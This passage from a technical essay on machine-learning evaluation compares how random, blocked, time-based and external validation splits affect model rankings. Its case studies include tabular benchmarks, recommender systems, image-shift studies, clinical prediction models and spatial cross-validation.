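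In the retest, training under a blocked split did not make a given configuration last longer, although blocked splits were better at identifying good configurations. Across the 112 matched configurations, the medians were 0.333 after training under the random split, 0.342 with a phone held out and 0.343 with a person held out, and the difference in learning-rate schedules is large enough to explain the gap. For networks using the three field components, the corresponding medians were further apart, at 0.319, 0.411 and 0.422, but those groups contained different mixtures of settings.

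### Boosted trees under time splits

The mine results concern one type of network with different inputs and settings. In *TabReD*, Rubachev, Kartashev and colleagues (2024) compared different types of model on tabular data. They reviewed 100 datasets from earlier benchmarks and judged that 53 might drift over time, but only 15 had the timestamps needed for a time split. They then assembled eight datasets with timestamps, four from public competitions and four from a large technology company, on tasks such as predicting house prices, loan defaults and delivery times.

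Each dataset had three splits by time and three random splits, all with the same numbers of training, tuning and test records, so a shortage of training data can't explain the differences, just as it couldn't in the rice study. The models compared were XGBoost (a version of boosted trees), a plain neural network, a network that first expands each number into a longer vector, and TabR, which looks up similar training records before making a prediction.

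XGBoost's lead over the neural networks shrank under time splits on six of the eight datasets. Rubachev and colleagues suggest that boosted trees may be less robust to drift and may exploit leakage over time in random splits. TabR beat the plain network on random splits of the cooking-time and insurance data, but the plain network was slightly ahead on both under the benchmark's standard time split. TabR relies on similar past records, so its advantage would be expected to shrink as those records become out of date.

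The change was modest, however. In the main benchmark, which used time splits throughout, XGBoost had an average rank of 2.9, ahead of 3.8 for the network with expanded inputs, 5.0 for the plain network and 6.0 for TabR. An analyst who chose XGBoost from a random split would usually have made a reasonable choice but overestimated its advantage. The group charted the comparison of splits for four models but did not report a rank correlation, so the size of the change is hard to compare with the results from the mine.

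### Grouped data in BeyondArena

BeyondArena, the benchmark from *Beyond IID*, covers a much wider range of tabular data. Its curators examined 1,128 datasets and kept 142. They judged that 103 needed a random split, 21 a time split and 18 a grouped split, their term for a blocked split. The benchmark compares 11 models and uses up to 60 outer splits per dataset.

To see what the wrong outer split would do, the curators also tested six models on random splits of two of the grouped datasets. The musk dataset, which contains several records per molecule, is used to predict whether a molecule is a musk. The other is used to predict how long programs will take to solve logic problems. Kendall's tau between the rankings from grouped and random splits was 0.60 for musk and 0.49 for the running times. If there are no ties, the two splits ranked about 20% and 25% of model pairs in opposite orders,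 respectively.

These changes are substantial, but two datasets chosen as examples can't show what is typical. A random split can also make a task too easy to separate the models, which partly explains the musk result. Nearly every model reached an error of zero on the random split, so tiny differences decided the order.

How a benchmark handles the block label can affect model rankings as much as the choice of split. In grouped datasets where each record has its own label, the benchmark normally removes the column that identifies the group. When the curators kept that column, the rank correlation (tau) between the new ranking and the old one was only 0.43. A comparison of two splits therefore needs to use the same preprocessing for both.

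#### Where foundation models fall behind

The benchmark focuses on tabular foundation models, which are pretrained on many tables. Given a new training table as context, they predict the test records without further fitting. These models did best on small datasets that called for random splits, and fell behind tuned conventional models on datasets that were large, grouped or split by time.

These properties overlap, so *Beyond IID* separates them with a regression across the 142 datasets. The regression predicts the best foundation model's rank among 28 entries from eight yes-or-no properties of each dataset. The table shows how many places the best foundation model loses for each property, first with that property alone in the regression and then with all eight.

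| Property | Places lost, property alone | Places lost, all eight included | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 100,000 training rows | 9.3 | 8.0 | 4.7 to 11.3 |
| Grouped split | 6.4 | 5.9 | 3.2 to 8.7 |
| Time split | 3.8 | 0.2 | −2.8 to 3.1 |

The foundation models seemed to do worse on time-split datasets mostly because 57% of those datasets are large, compared with 8% of the rest. Once size is accounted for, the estimated effect of time disappears, but its interval still includes a loss of about three places, so a moderate effect remains possible. Grouping is almost uncorrelated with size, and its effect is nearly the same (5.6 places) among datasets with at most 100,000 rows.

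The regression does not show why grouping is a problem for these models. They may rely heavily on training records that resemble the test record, which would work less well when the test record's group is missing from the table. Part of the deficit may come from preprocessing, because TabPFN-2.6, one of the foundation models, improved substantially on grouped data when the curators switched off the special handling. The result suggests that a leaderboard built on random-split datasets would favour the wrong kind of model for grouped data. However, it comes from comparing different datasets, each under its appropriate split, so it doesn't measure how a ranking changes when the same data are split in two ways.

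The grouped ranking is uncertain. The benchmark could distinguish 75.5% of the 351 pairs of entries on the random-split datasets, 43.9% on the time-split datasets and only 5.1% on the grouped ones. The 18 grouped datasets provide good evidence that the entries differ, but little evidence about the order of most of them. Several of the researchers helped develop the foundation models in the comparison, and some work for a company that builds them. The finding that these models fall behind on grouped data is contrary to the researchers' interests.

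### Recommending the next item

In one comparison of recommender systems, changing the split had a smaller effect than changing the test question. In *Time to Split*, Gusak, Volodkevich and colleagues (2025) studied systems that predict which film, song or product a user will choose next. Of the 75 recent papers they reviewed, 77% used a "leave-one-out" split, which in this field means holding out each user's final interaction. Users finish at different times, so the training data can include events that happened after a test event.

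The alternative is to set one cut-off date for all users and test on what happens later. The researchers used eight datasets and trained 320 versions of three neural recommenders. Their reference was the test they considered closest to real use, in which the system predicts each later interaction in turn, with access to everything the user did before it. They then measured how well other tests reproduced the reference ranking. They scored the recommendations with NDCG@10, which is higher when the right item is nearer the top of a list of ten.

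| What the system must predict | Same cut-off date for everyone | Average Kendall's tau with the reference |
|---|---|---|
| One later interaction, chosen at random | Yes | 0.91 |
| The user's last later interaction | Yes | 0.83 |
| The user's final interaction (leave-one-out) | No | 0.71 |
| The first interaction after the cut-off | Yes | 0.62 |
| All later interactions at once | Yes | 0.43 |

A tau of 0.71 means the rankings disagree on roughly one pair in seven, so leave-one-out gives an imperfect but useful ranking. Two of the tests that respected the cut-off date did worse. A split can prevent all leakage and still rank models on the wrong task. The first interaction after the date often begins a new session. In one set of film ratings, it came a median of 83 days after the previous rating, compared with 22 seconds in the reference test. Predicting all later interactions at once is also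 a different task from predicting the next one.

Many of the 320 versions were too poor to deploy. When Gusak and colleagues compared only the best version of each recommender, and added a simple nearest-neighbour method, the leave-one-out ranking closely matched the rankings from the more realistic tests. The ranking was stable across all the tests on two sets of product reviews. On one set of film ratings, however, the system that came first in the reference test came last when it had to predict everything at once.

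### Accuracy on the line

The strongest evidence that rankings hold comes from image recognition. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest neighbours and random forests to large neural networks. They tested each one on held-out data from the training distribution, as in a random split (an in-distribution test), and on data from a shifted distribution (an out-of-distribution test).

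Each model's accuracy under shift was plotted against its in-distribution accuracy, with each accuracy $a$ converted to $\Phi^{-1}(a)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. This transformation spreads out values near 0% and 100% without changing their order. In many cases the models fell almost exactly on a rising straight line, so their ranking held under shift. The line usually lay well below the diagonal because accuracy was lower under shift.

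| Dataset | What is new in the shifted test | $R^2$ of the line | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.2 | Photographs collected again by a similar procedure | 0.997 | 1,060 |
| ImageNet-V2 | Photographs collected again by a similar procedure | 0.996 | 219 |
| FMoW | Satellite images from later years, scored on the worst region | 0.984 | 162 |
| iWildCam, pretrained models | Wildlife photographs from new cameras | 0.881 | 66 |
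| iWildCam, models trained from scratch | Wildlife photographs from new cameras | 0.536 | 63 |
| Camelyon17 | Tissue images from a new hospital | No precise line | |

Model accuracies fall closest to a line in the repeated photograph collections. The other three datasets introduce new blocks. The ranking barely changed on later satellite images, changed moderately on images from new cameras, and did not carry over at all to a new hospital. Among models that were 95% accurate on tissue from familiar hospitals, accuracy at the new hospital ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%.

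#### What a tight line means for two models

Even a high $R^2$ does not guarantee the order of two close competitors. Suppose that the models scatter around the line independently, with normally distributed deviations of equal spread. Let two models' in-distribution scores differ by $d$ standard deviations of all the models' scores, measured on the stretched scale. The chance that they swap places under shift is then

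$$\Phi\left(-\frac{d}{\sqrt{2(1-R^2)/R^2}}\right)$$

| $R^2$ | Models 0.1 standard deviations apart | 0.5 apart | 1 apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.984 | 29% | 0.3% | Under 0.1% |
| 0.881 | 42% | 17% | 3% |
| 0.536 | 47% | 35% | 22% |

Miller and colleagues deliberately included very weak models as well as strong ones, and a wide range of accuracies makes a high $R^2$ easier to obtain. The final candidates in a real project usually have much closer accuracies. With an $R^2$ of 0.984, their ranking may still change under shift, but picking the wrong one loses little accuracy because their scores under shift will also be close. If the $R^2$ is 0.536, even a model that clearly wins on the random split can score far below the best model under shift.

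#### When the line should hold

Miller and colleagues also derived the line for a simple case. Two equally common classes have labels $y=1$ and $y=-1$. The inputs for each class follow a normal distribution centred on $\mu y$, with variance $\sigma^2$ in every direction. A linear classifier with weights $\theta$ predicts the sign of $\theta\cdot x$, and its accuracy is

$$\text{acc} = \Phi\left(\frac{\theta\cdot\mu}{\sigma\lVert\theta\rVert}\right)$$

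Now let the centre move from $\mu$ to $\alpha\mu+\beta\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is a direction of length 1, and let the spread change from $\sigma$ to $\gamma\sigma$. Putting the new values into the formula gives the accuracy under shift:

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}') = \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}) + \frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\cdot\frac{\theta\cdot\Delta}{\lVert\theta\rVert}$$

The first term on the right is the same straight line for every classifier. The second depends on how strongly a classifier's weights point in the direction of the shift. If that direction is random and there are many inputs, it is nearly perpendicular to any learned weights. The second term is then close to zero for every classifier, and the ranking does not change.

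New blocks often change the data in a direction that only some models use. For example, a new person in the mine changes the angle of the phone, which affects only the networks that take attitude as an input. The second term then differs between models, and the ranking reverses if that difference outweighs the lead in the first term. This is another form of the reversal condition from the block-offset model.

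A shift in a random direction can also weaken the linear fit if it changes how the inputs vary together. Miller and colleagues tested this by adding noise to the CIFAR-10 photographs. The fit had an $R^2$ of 0.44 when the noise was independent from pixel to pixel, and 0.93 when the noise had the same correlations between pixels as the photographs.

Users rarely know the direction of the shift in advance. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) describes a check that needs no labels from the new block. It measures how often pairs of neural networks agree with each other on familiar data and how often they agree on shifted data. When these two rates are linearly related across pairs, the networks' accuracies on the two datasets tend to be linearly related too. Unlabelled records from the new block can therefore give some indication of whether the old ranking will hold.

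### Exceptions to the line

Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) later showed on several datasets, in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, that higher accuracy under shift sometimes requires lower in-distribution accuracy. In those cases, selecting models by in-distribution score will miss the ones that do best under shift. A comparison limited to models selected this way will also miss the inverse correlation, so earlier studies could have overlooked it.

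*Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) identifies one way a model can do well on familiar data but poorly under distribution shift. If the training data are noisy, the model can fit the noise using nuisance features, which are inputs with no stable connection to the label. It then makes errors when those features shift. The paper proves a lower bound on the error of a linear classifier under these conditions.

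The choice of benchmark may also explain why the line appears so often. In an example from Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications*, most training photographs of cows show grass and most of camels show sand, so a classifier can learn to recognise the background. New photographs expose this shortcut only if some cows stand on sand or some camels on grass. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that many popular benchmarks contain no such harmful change, and that the line is an artefact of tests in which the shortcuts still work.

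This is a strong argument against using those benchmarks to show that shortcuts are harmless, but it doesn't show that the line misleads every user. If the same shortcuts hold in next year's satellite images, a model that uses them will keep working, and its random-split rank will be informative. The rank's usefulness therefore depends on how often the new blocks in a particular application break a shortcut, which a general benchmark can't measure.

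#### Averages that hide a reversal

A line can also hide reversals within the shifted data. Suppose that 80% of the cases from new blocks are of an easy type and 20% are of a hard type, with these invented accuracies:

| Model | Familiar data | Easy new cases | Hard new cases | All new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| B | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.78 |

Model A leads on familiar data and on the new cases as a whole, but Model B is better by 20 points for a user whose next block contains only hard cases.

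Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, found that average accuracy can conceal reversals in how models rank on widely used benchmarks. Their method, OODSelect, searches the shifted test data for subsets on which higher accuracy on the original distribution no longer predicts higher accuracy. A search for exceptions will usually find some, even by chance, but they argue that these subsets are coherent in meaning and so could correspond to a real kind of case. The results do not show how often a user will meet a block made up of the affected cases.

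In a blocked split, a model can rank highest on average across ten held-out hospitals and still fail badly at two of them, so the score for each block is worth reporting alongside the average.

### Models that tie on a random split

A ranking can also fail because the models score the same on the random split. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models from the same training data that do equally well on held-out data but behave differently in use.

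A small example with the mill's optical instrument shows why more random test data would not help. Suppose that protein depends on the absorbance at one wavelength, $x_1$, and that a second reading, $x_2$, equals $x_1$ in every sample the mill has measured. After scaling, the mill could use any model of the form

$$\hat y = w x_1 + (1-w)x_2$$

Since $x_1=x_2$, all of these models make identical predictions for any $w$, so their random-split errors are equal however large the test set is.

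Suppose the mill now buys an instrument that reads $x_2$ too high by $\delta$. Each prediction rises by $(1-w)\delta$, which adds $(1-w)^2\delta^2$ to the mean squared error if the original errors averaged zero. The increase is zero for a model with $w=1$, $0.25\delta^2$ for one with $w=0.5$, and $\delta^2$ for one with $w=0$. If the instrument had instead read $x_1$ too high, the order would reverse. A test on one new instrument therefore ranks the tied models, but that ranking may be wrong for the next instrument.

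Real inputs are rarely identical, so real models tie only approximately. Random details of training, such as the starting weights, can then influence how much a model relies on each input. In the extreme case of the tissue images, models with the same accuracy at familiar hospitals differed by up to 45 points at the new one. Chance in training did not fully explain this variation, which remained wide when Miller and colleagues averaged ten training runs of each model. Strong data augmentation reduced the variation but did not remove it.

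Part of the variation may come from the test data. Images from one slide or hospital resemble each other, so thousands of images can contain far fewer independent cases. In an experiment with CIFAR-10 photographs, Miller and colleagues replaced varied images with many altered copies of a few originals. This increased the variation under shift much more when they did it to the test set than to the training set. A large difference between two models at one new hospital may therefore reflect that hospital more than how the models would rank at another.

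## What external validation adds

A blocked split tests a model on a hospital or season that was left out of its training data, but all the blocks usually come from one study, in which one team decided which patients to include, how to measure them and what to count as a positive case. External validation tests the finished model, unchanged, on data collected separately, often with different equipment, inclusion rules and label definitions.

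Leave-one-block-out evaluates a procedure for building models, because it fits a new model each time it holds out a block, whereas external validation evaluates one fitted model, including its preprocessing and its cut-off for a positive result. *Fracture Risk Prediction in Adults Over 50 Years Old* (2026) uses a typical design. It compares candidate models on 20 random splits of one cohort, then trains the final models on that whole cohort and applies them to a second cohort without refitting. It tests FRAX, an existing fracture-risk calculator, on both cohorts. If FRAX and the new models all do worse in the second cohort, fractures are probably harder to predict in those patients.

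Researchers disagree about what counts as external validation. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, by Van Calster and three colleagues, includes tests on later patients from the same hospital, while Pennestrì (2025) counts any data from the same facility as internal. By the first definition, the walk through the silver mine 34 months after the original recordings was a small external validation. A later test at the same place can reveal drift, but many local conditions will be the same as before.

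Those habits include how the label is defined. Van Calster and colleagues cite a review of 27 delirium studies in which staff used anything from formal rating scales to ward nurses' observations, and checked patients once a day in some studies and more often in others. The recorded incidence varied widely as a result. If all the hospitals in a study follow one protocol, no blocked split of its data can show how a model performs under a different one.

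More precise measurements at a new hospital can worsen a model's calibration, the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. Suppose half the variance in a blood-test reading is noise. A linear model trained on these readings learns a slope half as steep as the true one, which is right for noisy readings. At a hospital with a precise test, that slope is too shallow, so the predictions stay too close to the average.

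### MRI scans from two more sites

In *MRIQC*, Esteban, Birman and colleagues (2017) compared random folds, leave-one-site-out validation and testing on a separate dataset for the same task. They trained classifiers on 1,101 brain scans from 17 sites to decide whether a scan was good enough to use, based on 64 measures of noise, blur and other faults. The separate dataset had 265 scans from two other sites.

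| Outer split | Inner split | Cross-validation AUC | AUC on the separate dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-fold | Five-fold | 0.87 | 0.68 |
| Ten-fold | Leave-one-site-out | 0.86 | 0.71 |
| Leave-one-site-out | Five-fold | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| Leave-one-site-out | Leave-one-site-out | 0.71 | 0.68 |

Ten-fold cross-validation overstated the AUC on the new sites by 0.15 to 0.19, while leave-one-site-out, the blocked split, overstated it by only 0.03. That close match was partly luck. The AUC varied widely between the 17 sites, with a standard deviation of 0.15, and the separate dataset had an unusual fault.

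The final classifier caught only 28% of the scans the expert had rejected. Esteban and colleagues examined the ones it missed and found a ghosting artifact, a faint displaced copy of the image, which affected about 18% of the separate dataset. Without the affected scans, the classifier's AUC rose from 0.71 to 0.83 and it caught 46% of the rejected scans. The leave-one-site-out estimate would then have looked too pessimistic. Leave-one-site-out validation could not have revealed the ghosting, because none of the 17 training sites had it.

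Inconsistent labelling also badly affected the score on the separate dataset in an early version of the study, because an expert had rated the training scans under a different protocol. For the final version, two experts rated all the scans under one protocol, and one of them rated the whole separate dataset. The published score therefore reflects new sites and a new fault, but not a new way of labelling.

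The study provides little evidence about rankings. Under leave-one-site-out validation, a random forest had an AUC of 0.73, and two support vector machines had AUCs of 0.68 and 0.64. Only the random forest was tested on the separate dataset, so the ranking of the three models there is unknown.

### Milk from another farm

In *Robustness of near-infrared calibration models for the prediction of milk constituents*, Melfsen, Hartung and Haeussermann (2012) found that data from another place was not the hardest test, although one would expect it to be. They recorded 3,119 spectra of raw milk during 354 milkings on three farms over six months, and predicted fat, protein and lactose.

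Their score was the RPD, the standard deviation of the reference values divided by the prediction error. An RPD of 1 means the model does about as well as always predicting the average. The share of variation a model leaves unexplained is roughly $1/\text{RPD}^2$, so an RPD of 2 leaves a quarter unexplained and an RPD of 10 leaves 1%.

With a random split within each farm, the RPD was around 10 for fat, 5 for protein and 3 for lactose. When the models trained on the first two thirds of the visits to a farm and predicted the rest, the RPD fell to around 2 for protein and 1 for lactose. With an RPD of around 1, the lactose model was almost useless for the same farm's later milk, although it had seemed to work well under the random split.

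Models trained on two farms and tested on the third did better than that, so the combined data from two other farms apparently predicted a farm's later results better than its own earlier data did. Melfsen and colleagues attribute the improvement mainly to the greater variety of feed and cows in the training data. Adding data from the test farm improved the predictions further.

Two whole farms also supply more spectra than two thirds of one farm, so variety may not be the only reason. The RPD also depends on how much the milk in the test set varies. The test on the third farm, which Melfsen and colleagues call external, is closer to leave-one-farm-out because the spectra all came from one project over the same six months. It doesn't show how the models would do with another team's instrument and reference laboratory.

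In later work on milk sensors, *Near infrared spectroscopic sensor system for milk composition* reports errors below 0.2 percentage points for all three components on 1,326 subsequent samples, but the predictions still drifted over time. The average error over a whole test period can be low even while the error is growing.

### One site is one draw

A single external dataset comes from one of many places where a model might be used. Its score at site $j$ can be written as

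$$\hat\theta_j = \mu + u_j + e_j$$

Here $\mu$ is the model's average performance over all possible sites, $u_j$ is the site's deviation from that average, and $e_j$ is sampling error. Testing more patients at the site reduces $e_j$ but does not change $u_j$.

A model's performance can vary widely between sites. Van Calster and colleagues describe a model for predicting deaths among hospital patients with COVID-19, tested on 24 cohorts from 16 countries. The pooled AUC was 0.77, but the 95% prediction interval for a new cohort ran from 0.63 to 0.87. The ratio of actual to predicted deaths averaged 0.65, with an interval from 0.23 to 1.89. A hospital adopting the model could therefore see anywhere from about a quarter to nearly twice the number of deaths the model predicts.

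The same reasoning applies to the difference between two models, because some of the variation between sites affects only one of them. Suppose model A's lead over model B is normally distributed across sites, with mean $\delta$ and standard deviation $\tau$. B is then better at a share $\Phi(-\delta/\tau)$ of sites. With $\delta = 0.01$ and $\tau = 0.02$, that share is 31%. A very large dataset from one of those sites would show convincingly that B is better there, but A would still be better at most sites.

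A model that has learned the right relation can also score lower on external data because the patients there are more alike, which makes it harder to separate high-risk from low-risk patients. Van Calster and colleagues cite a study of 104 cardiovascular models in which the median AUC was 0.76 in the development data and 0.64 in external data. Adjusting for differences in the patients raised the external median to 0.68, so about a third of the fall came from testing on a more uniform group.

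*Rethinking external validation for the target population* (2026) describes a model trained at four hospitals and tested at a fifth. A gap in performance remained even when the external patients were chosen to resemble the training patients. The likely reason is concept shift, which matching patients on their inputs does not remove.

### Holding out each study in turn

Researchers with several datasets can estimate how much a model's performance varies between sites before they release it. Internal-external cross-validation does this by using whole studies or hospitals as the blocks, so the test includes differences in protocol between studies. The researchers then fit the final model on all the data.

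Cross-study validation reverses the proportions by training on one dataset and testing on each of the others, which gives a table with a score for each pair of training and test datasets. This suits a researcher who has one dataset and wants an algorithm whose models will work elsewhere. A researcher who plans to pool all the datasets learns more from internal-external validation.

#### Breast cancer in eight datasets

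*Cross-study validation for the assessment of prediction algorithms* (Bernau, Riester and colleagues, 2014) compared this method with ordinary cross-validation. The models used gene activity in breast tumours to predict how long patients would live without the cancer spreading. The score was the C-index, the probability that a model predicts a higher risk for whichever of two patients has the event first. A C-index of 0.5 is chance, as with the AUC.

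In Bernau's thesis, *Wrapper Algorithms and their Performance Assessment on High-dimensional Molecular Data* (2014), ordinary four-fold cross-validation within each dataset produced C-indices about 0.06 higher than tests on other datasets. A shortage of training data can't explain the lower cross-study scores, because the cross-study models were trained on a whole dataset and the cross-validated models on only three quarters of it.

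The effect on the ranking depends on the summary statistic. The next table ranks the six algorithms by median score and by upper quartile (the score that a quarter of the results exceed). It excludes two datasets on which cross-study prediction was close to chance.

| Algorithm | Median, cross-validation | Median, cross-study | Upper quartile, cross-validation | Upper quartile, cross-study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
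| Ridge regression | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Plusminus (uses only the sign of each gene's effect) | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| SuperPC (compresses selected genes) | 3 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| LASSO | 4 | 6 | 1 | 6 |
| Unicox (combines single-gene models) | 5 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| CoxBoost (boosted regression) | 6 | 5 | 6 | 5 |

Kendall's tau between the two methods' rankings is 0.60 for the median and 0.07 for the upper quartile. LASSO falls from first to last in the upper-quartile ranking, but its first place depends on the best few of only six cross-validation scores. By the median, ridge regression ranks first under both methods. When all eight datasets are included, the two median rankings are identical.

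Bernau and colleagues conclude that the algorithms that do best in cross-validation may be suboptimal on independent data. Their real data support this conclusion less well than their warning that cross-validation inflates scores. The same algorithm ranked first in cross-validation and on independent data, whether ranked by median or average score, and with or without the two odd datasets.

Bernau's simulations give stronger support. They generated 1,000 collections of eight datasets modelled on the real ones, so the true ranking of the models was known. With the outlying studies removed, the median rank correlation (tau) with the true ranking was 0.8 for cross-study validation and 0.6 for cross-validation. The comparison favours cross-study validation by design, because the "true" ranking is based on performance on other studies, but that is also the ranking that matters to someone who will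 use the model elsewhere.

Cross-study validation was also better than cross-validation at exposing outlier datasets. On one of the two outliers, cross-validation gave SuperPC and Unicox fairly good scores, even though prediction between that dataset and the others mostly failed. Trippa, Parmigiani and colleagues (2015), in *Bayesian nonparametric cross-study validation of prediction methods*, developed a statistical method for finding a subset of studies similar enough to compare algorithms reliably. Leaving out the other studies makes the ranking more stable, but a future hospital may resemble one of them.

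### Recent changes of order

Most published models are never externally validated. *Machine learning models for identifying prediabetes* (2026) reviewed 110 models and found that only one had an independent external validation. That model's AUC was 0.590 in one outside cohort and 0.523 in another. *Passive Sensing for Mental Health Monitoring Using Machine Learning* (2025), a review of studies with wearables and smartphones, found external validation in one of 42 studies.

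In *Structured Screen-and-Select for Ultra-High-Dimensional Variable Selection* (2026), the top-ranked model changed between internal and external validation. The study predicted cancer patients' survival from gene activity, clinical data or both. Internally, the paper's own gene-selection method combined with clinical data had the highest C-index. In an external cohort, an older selection method combined with clinical data had the highest, at 0.672.

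The change in winner made little practical difference. A model that used only clinical data scored 0.668 externally. The new winner, which also used gene data, scored 0.004 higher, but its predicted survival probabilities were slightly less accurate than the clinical model's. Models that used only gene data did worse, and one was no better than chance. The finding that gene data added almost nothing in the new cohort is more useful to a user than the change in winner.

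In a gastric cancer study, the model ranking appears to reverse when external results are compared with training results. *Peripheral endocrine–nutritional machine learning signature predicts short-term response to neoadjuvant immunochemotherapy* (2026) compared ten algorithms on 738 patients. Tree ensembles had AUCs of 0.98 to 0.99 on their training data, against 0.873 for logistic regression. On external data, logistic regression and its two penalised versions led with 0.830, ahead of AdaBoost (0.814), a random forest (0.802) and XGBoost (0.792).

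The study attributes the trees' losses to overfitting, but it measures those losses from training scores, which a random split doesn't use to rank models. Logistic regression did slightly better on the external data than on the internal test set, where it scored 0.816. The reversal shows that training scores are a poor guide, but not that a random split would have picked the wrong model.

Flexible models can also keep their ranking in external data. *Explainable machine learning for 2-year functional outcomes in older adults* (2026), a study of patients after a brain haemorrhage, reports internal AUCs of 0.839 for a random forest, 0.794 for nearest neighbours and 0.773 for boosted trees (LightGBM). In external data, these fell to 0.787, 0.752 and 0.693.

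Many external datasets are too small to rank close competitors. *Development and external validation of a diagnostic model* (2026) tested six models that distinguish major depression from bipolar disorder. Their external AUCs ranged from 0.679 to 0.717, and the 95% interval for the best model, 0.662 to 0.770, includes the scores of all the others.

### Can a model ever be validated?

Van Calster and colleagues argue that nobody should call a clinical model "externally valid", because patients and measurements differ between places and change over time. A successful external test covers one place and period, so it can't support a general claim about the model.

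EuroSCORE, a model that predicts deaths after heart surgery, illustrates the third reason. In data on 317,292 operations in Britain and Ireland from 2001 to 2011, the predicted death rate was 5.6% at the start, when the actual rate was 4.1%. By the end, the model predicted 7.6% and the actual rate was 2.8%. Its AUC stayed between 0.79 and 0.85, with no steady decline. The model could still distinguish higher-risk from lower-risk patients, but its risk estimates had become far too high, which a comparison of models by AUC alone would not have shown.

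Using a model can also make its predictions wrong. If doctors treat the patients it flags and the treatment works, fewer of them die than the model predicted. No dataset from before deployment contains this effect.

No finite number of tests can guarantee that a model will succeed at the next site, but Van Calster and colleagues accept that good results from tens of varied locations would be reassuring. In practice, they object to treating one favourable test as sufficient proof that a model works. They question journals that require "an external validation" with every new model, because researchers may respond by reporting the one setting where the model did well.

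Youssef (2023), in *All models are local*, proposes replacing external validation with recurrent local validation, which means testing a model repeatedly at the site that uses it. On this view, success at another hospital does not guarantee that a model will work locally or show that it is clinically useful. In *The validation of prediction models deserves more recognition*, Mansmann and Ön expect algorithms to produce clinical models on an industrial scale, and ask how anyone will know which are fit for use.

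Local validation gives the most relevant answer for one hospital, but a small hospital may not have enough cases. A common rule of thumb for external validation is to have at least 100 to 200 cases in the rarer outcome group, which means 2,000 to 4,000 patients if 5% have the outcome. A hospital that can't wait for that many has to rely partly on results from elsewhere, and it can use the spread of those results to judge how much to trust them.

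#### What reporting guidance asks for

The TRIPOD+AI statement of 2024 is the current reporting guideline for clinical prediction models, whether they use regression or machine learning. Researchers following it should describe how the development and evaluation data differ in setting, eligibility, outcome and predictors, and report any results on how performance varied between clusters such as hospitals. A companion guideline, TRIPOD-Cluster, covers data from several hospitals or studies. Both are reporting guidelines, so neither requires researchers to obtain an external dataset.

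*Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)* (Riley, Archer and colleagues, 2024) explains how to carry out an external validation, from obtaining a good dataset to judging whether the model is clinically useful. Van Calster and colleagues recommend developing models on data from several places and using internal-external cross-validation to measure how much performance varies. They also advise a local validation study before a hospital adopts a model, and monitoring and updating afterwards, especially where calibration is poor.

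## When blocked splits mislead, and how to match them to deployment

A blocked split can make a model look worse than it will be in use, and can rank the wrong model first, when the held-out blocks differ more from the training data than the deployment cases will. Researchers have argued about this problem most in environmental mapping, where a model trains on measurements from a limited number of places and predicts a value for every cell of a map. Maps suit the question because the analyst knows in advance which cells the model will have to predict. In a simulation, researchers can also compute the true error over every cell and compare it with the estimate from each split.

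Ecologists usually divide the study area into blocks, either squares or clusters of points, and hold out one block at a time, which they call spatial cross-validation. In a variant called buffered leave-one-out, they hold out a single point and remove every training point within a fixed radius of it. Both methods address spatial autocorrelation, the tendency of nearby places to resemble each other.

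The choice of split has a large effect on the score. Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer (2026), in *Moving Beyond Spatial and Random Cross-Validation in Environmental Modelling*, cite work by Ploton and colleagues on forest biomass in central Africa, where $R^2$ ranged from 0.14 to 0.53 depending on the evaluation strategy. They also cite a global map of nematode abundance, where $R^2$ fell from 0.46 with random folds to 0.19 with spatial folds, and a global map of a leaf measurement, where it fell from 0.62 to 0.30. Gaps this large show that the splits measure different things, but they don't show which score is closer to the map's accuracy.

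### The argument against spatial blocks

Roberts and colleagues recommend blocked cross-validation for data with this kind of structure, but they describe its main weakness as well, which is that it can force a model to extrapolate, or predict for inputs outside the range of its training data. Climate changes gradually across a landscape, so neighbouring places often have similar conditions, and holding out the northernmost block may remove all the coldest sites from training. The final model is trained on all the data, including those cold sites, so it may never have to extrapolate in this way.

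Wadoux, Heuvelink and colleagues (2021) go further in *Spatial cross-validation is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy*, arguing that nobody should use the method to assess a map. They define map accuracy as an average over every cell, such as the root mean square error (RMSE), including cells right next to a training point.

They recommend estimating this error from a probability sample, in which every cell has a known, non-zero chance of selection. The estimated mean squared error is then unbiased no matter how similar neighbouring cells are, because the randomness comes from the choice of cells. Similarity between training and test points is therefore not a flaw in itself. Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer, who defend spatial methods for some tasks, agree that only a probability sample gives an unbiased estimate.

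Spatial cross-validation tests a model only at places far from its training data, where predictions tend to be worse. Whether it therefore overstates the map's error depends on where the samples are. If they cover the map evenly, almost every cell has a training point nearby, so the test is too hard. If they all come from a few districts, much of the map is far from any sample, and a test at long distances may be realistic.

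Wadoux and colleagues argue that analysts can't fix the problem by adjusting the blocks, because large blocks are needed to make the test points independent of the training points, while small blocks are needed to avoid extrapolation. But this conflict exists only if independence is the goal. If an analyst instead tries to reproduce the distances between training and prediction points in deployment, those distances determine how far apart the training and test points should be.

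Critics of blocked splits also object that the results depend on the block size or buffer radius, which the analyst chooses. This is a fair criticism of any fixed rule. A random split has no such setting, but an analyst who uses one still assumes that the map's cells lie about as close to the training points as the training points lie to each other.

### Forest biomass in the Amazon

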